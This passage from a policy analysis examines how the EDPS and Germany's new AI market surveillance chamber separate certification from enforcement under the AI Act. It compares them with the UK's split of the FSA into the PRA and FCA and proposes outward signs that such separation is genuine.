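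The EDPS promises a transparent procedure for certification decisions and appeals against them. Its rules of procedure date from 2020, four years before the AI Act. Wiewiórowski was considering a reform for cooperation between its data protection and AI roles, but the EDPS does not seem to have published it by early December 2026.

A useful reform would have to set out in writing whether a unit must make a written request for a file, who can refuse, and whether refusals are recorded. It would also have to establish whether the Supervisor receives both opinions or one agreed summary when the units disagree about the cameras. Without written rules, the separation depends on the habits of the people in charge. Wiewiórowski's five-year term ran from December 2019, and the selection procedure for the next term was still under way in 2025. A new Supervisor could quickly change an unwritten practice,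 but would have to change published rules in public.

Having a single head remains the weak point, but the EDPS could reduce the problem without a new law. The Supervisor could probably delegate the signing of certificates to a senior official and sign only enforcement decisions. Article 33 of the AI Act also lets a notified body subcontract parts of an assessment if the vendor agrees, so the EDPS could have an outside laboratory test the cameras. The EDPS would remain fully responsible for the certificate, but its investigators would be checking the laboratory's tests instead of a colleague's.

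### Germany's independent chamber

For the most sensitive uses, Germany created an independent AI market surveillance chamber (UKIM) inside the Bundesnetzagentur. It supervises high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes, except those of the states' own public bodies. It may not examine whether the police had permission, or good reason, to use a system in a particular case. The chamber can order the Federal Police to stop using a system but cannot fine them, because German authorities cannot fine public bodies under the AI Act.

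The chamber consists of the agency's president, who chairs it, and its two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. While working for the chamber, agency staff answer only to its members. The chamber may not ask for or accept instructions, and it must report to the Bundestag every year.

Article 74(8) requires any alternative to a data protection authority to meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the police data protection directive. The chamber's position on the main ones is mixed:

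| Condition in the directive | The German chamber |
|---|---|
| Members take no instructions and are free from outside influence | Guaranteed for chamber work, but the digital ministry oversees the agency's other AI work, which the same people run |
| A transparent appointment, and members with the right qualifications, especially in data protection | Members sit because of their posts at the agency, and the law sets no special qualifications |
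| Its own staff, whom it chooses and directs | Agency staff, under the members' sole direction while they work for the chamber |
| A separate, public budget | It uses the agency's staff and money |

The Court of Justice has been strict about such conditions. In *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10, 2012), it ruled that Austria's data protection commission was not completely independent, although nobody could give it instructions. A superior supervised the official who managed its daily business, its office belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor could demand information about its work at any time. The German chamber is better protected, because its staff answer only to the members and the members head the agency. But the president has to follow the ministry's line on ordinary AI supervision and ignore it when sitting in the chamber, and a company that loses a case there will probably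 raise this.

Simmons & Simmons describe a further legal doubt. The Act lets a state "designate" an authority for these systems, which may mean choosing one that already exists, but Germany created the chamber for this purpose. Other language versions of the Act leave more room for creating a new one, so this objection looks weaker than the one about independence.

Sombetzki (2026), in a statement for a Bundestag hearing, objected that the bill did not explain how the chamber would secure its independence and expertise. Some in the Bundestag wanted a separate department instead, like the one for the Digital Services Act. The government had considered both that and making the whole agency independent, but chose to follow the model of the agency's existing ruling chambers because it found this most practical. The closest parallel is the president's chamber, where the same three people decide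 on matters such as radio spectrum.

KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of AI companies, welcomed the chamber because it expected specialised and independent supervision to make enforcement more uniform. That is a fair point about the federal level, but the chamber's members also have other interests in AI. The president, who chairs the chamber, has called the agency an enabler of the AI ecosystem, yet the chamber may have to stop the Federal Police from using a German company's product.

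The agency also advises public bodies, on request, about whether a system is high-risk. The responsible ministry pays for the advice under an agreement with the agency. If the agency told the Federal Police that a system was not high-risk, the chamber might later have to decide that the president's own agency had been wrong. The law requires the agency to publish the main reasons for its advice, so outsiders can at least compare the advice with the chamber's decision.

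Certification will be harder still. As the authority under Article 74(8), the chamber should also be the notified body for police and border biometrics, but the German law sets it up for market surveillance and does not explain how it should certify. Different staff could handle certification and surveillance, but the same three members would decide whether to issue a certificate and whether to withdraw it. The EDPS has the same problem with its single Supervisor, and having three members does not solve it if all three vote on both decisions.

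The German law also lets market surveillance authorities, data protection authorities and the cartel office exchange information, including business secrets, where this is strictly necessary for their tasks under that law and the AI Act. They may use this information in their proceedings. The rule covers exchange between authorities, so it does not settle whether the agency's sandbox team may pass a company's file to the chamber.

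The legislators made an unusual rule for tax offices. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. If they do not agree by the deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which is responsible for the tax authority. The government wanted to protect tax secrecy and the tax administration's constitutional position, but the rule also allows the ministry to end a dispute about its own officials by letting the deadline pass.

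### Splitting the Financial Services Authority

Until 2013, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised both the safety of financial firms and their treatment of customers. Northern Rock failed in 2007, and the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008. The FSA later examined its own record and found that only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the capital and liquidity risks that banks were taking.

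The American debate after the financial crisis was about regulators neglecting customers, and it led to the creation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In Britain, the regulator had neglected bank safety, and the government concluded that no single body could concentrate on both the soundness of global banks and the sales practices of small advisers. Either mandate can therefore crowd out the other, depending on which one politicians and the press are watching.

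The FSA prepared for the split by dividing its staff into two internal units in April 2012, and the legal split followed on 1 April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, now supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of all firms and the financial soundness of the smaller ones. The FCA therefore had more than one mandate from the start, and it gained competition powers in 2015.

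The law clearly divides decisions between the PRA and the FCA. The PRA licenses new banks but needs the FCA's consent. The two must coordinate and maintain a published agreement on how they do so, and the head of each sits on the other's governing body. If the FCA plans an action that could threaten financial stability, the PRA can order it to hold back, and normally has to publish the order. Outsiders can therefore find out whether safety or customer protection gave way when the two conflict, whereas a manager inside the FSA could have settled the same conflict informally and in private.

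Some companies deal with both the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many could not use their accounts for weeks. The two regulators investigated together, and in December 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million for the same failed project.

Reviews have reached no clear conclusion about the split. In 2014 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the new regulators together cost more to run than the FSA had, but said it was too early to judge whether they gave value for money. When the Treasury asked firms about coordination in 2019, many complained about overlapping demands. Since 2020 the regulators have published a joint calendar of planned rules and requests, which a single regulator would probably not have needed.

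The review most damaging to the new system concerned London Capital & Finance, which sold risky bonds to about 11,600 people and collapsed in January 2019. Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, reported in 2020 that the FCA had failed to supervise the company properly and had mishandled warnings. This was a conduct failure at a regulator that Parliament had created to concentrate on conduct. Her review covered one company, not the split, but her findings show that a regulator with a narrower mandate can still neglect it.

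Banks now hold much more capital than they did in 2007, but international rules required the increase. A reformed FSA would have had to enforce those rules too, and nobody can say what else it would have achieved. Governments have since moved towards combining regulators as well. In March 2025 the British government decided to abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and move its work mainly into the FCA, because some payment companies had to deal with three regulators.

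Splitting the EDPS in the same way would mean amending the AI Act and creating a new EU body for around 80 institutions. That is a lot of change for a problem that lies mostly in certification. Legislators could remove the worst conflict by moving only certification to another notified body and leaving the EDPS's other mandates together. There is no general trend to follow, since the Netherlands merged three regulators into the ACM in the same year that Britain split one.

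### How can an outsider tell whether a separation is real?

Any regulator can draw two boxes on an organisation chart. A vendor, a traveller or a court needs to know whether the boxes affect what officials do, and some signs are visible from outside:

| Sign | EDPS | German chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting lines | The AI Unit has its own head, but the Supervisor is above both sides | Staff answer only to the chamber while working for it, but its members also run the agency |
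| Separate people for certification and investigation | Planned | Not in the law |
| Published rules for sharing files inside the body | Under consideration | None in the law, which covers sharing between authorities |
| Documents name the capacity | Yes, in its guidance and plans | The chamber has its own name and tasks, so its decisions should be easy to recognise |
| Separate public reporting | A chapter in the EDPS's annual report | Its own yearly report to the Bundestag |

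Reporting lines matter most at the top, where the French Banking Commission's separation failed in *Dubus*. It is therefore useful to ask who can change an official's conclusion and who decides on that official's promotion. If the same person holds these powers on both sides of the separation, the staff's work is protected only until it reaches that person.

Published rules for sharing files are more useful if someone records each request. The ECB has had written rules since 2014, yet outside auditors could not fully check how it applied them. For the EDPS, a short yearly table would be enough. It could show how many requests the units made to each other, how many the receiving unit refused and how many the Supervisor decided. Outsiders can also ask for individual documents, though the EDPS can refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation. It received 72 such requests in 2025, more than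 in any previous year.

A decision should name the law it applies, the unit that investigated and the person who signed. If the system is certified, the decision should also state that nobody who worked on the certificate took part. The vendor can check this against the names on its correspondence. A notice at the front of a guidance document is weaker evidence that the regulator keeps its roles separate, because writing one takes almost no effort.

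Disagreement between its units is harder for a regulator to fake. Suppose two independent units would disagree in one case out of ten. They would agree in all of their first ten joint cases about a third of the time, so a few cases without disagreement are weak evidence that the units lack independence. The chance that they would agree in fifty cases in a row is only about one in two hundred. If fifty cases pass without a recorded disagreement, it is more likely that the units settle their differences before anyone writes them down, or that they are not independent.

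The most convincing evidence would be a decision that embarrasses the regulator. If the EDPS withdrew one of its own certificates and explained what its examiners had missed, few people would doubt its investigators afterwards. The EDPS cannot do this until it has certified something. The German chamber's first report, covering 2026, is due sooner, by 31 March 2027.
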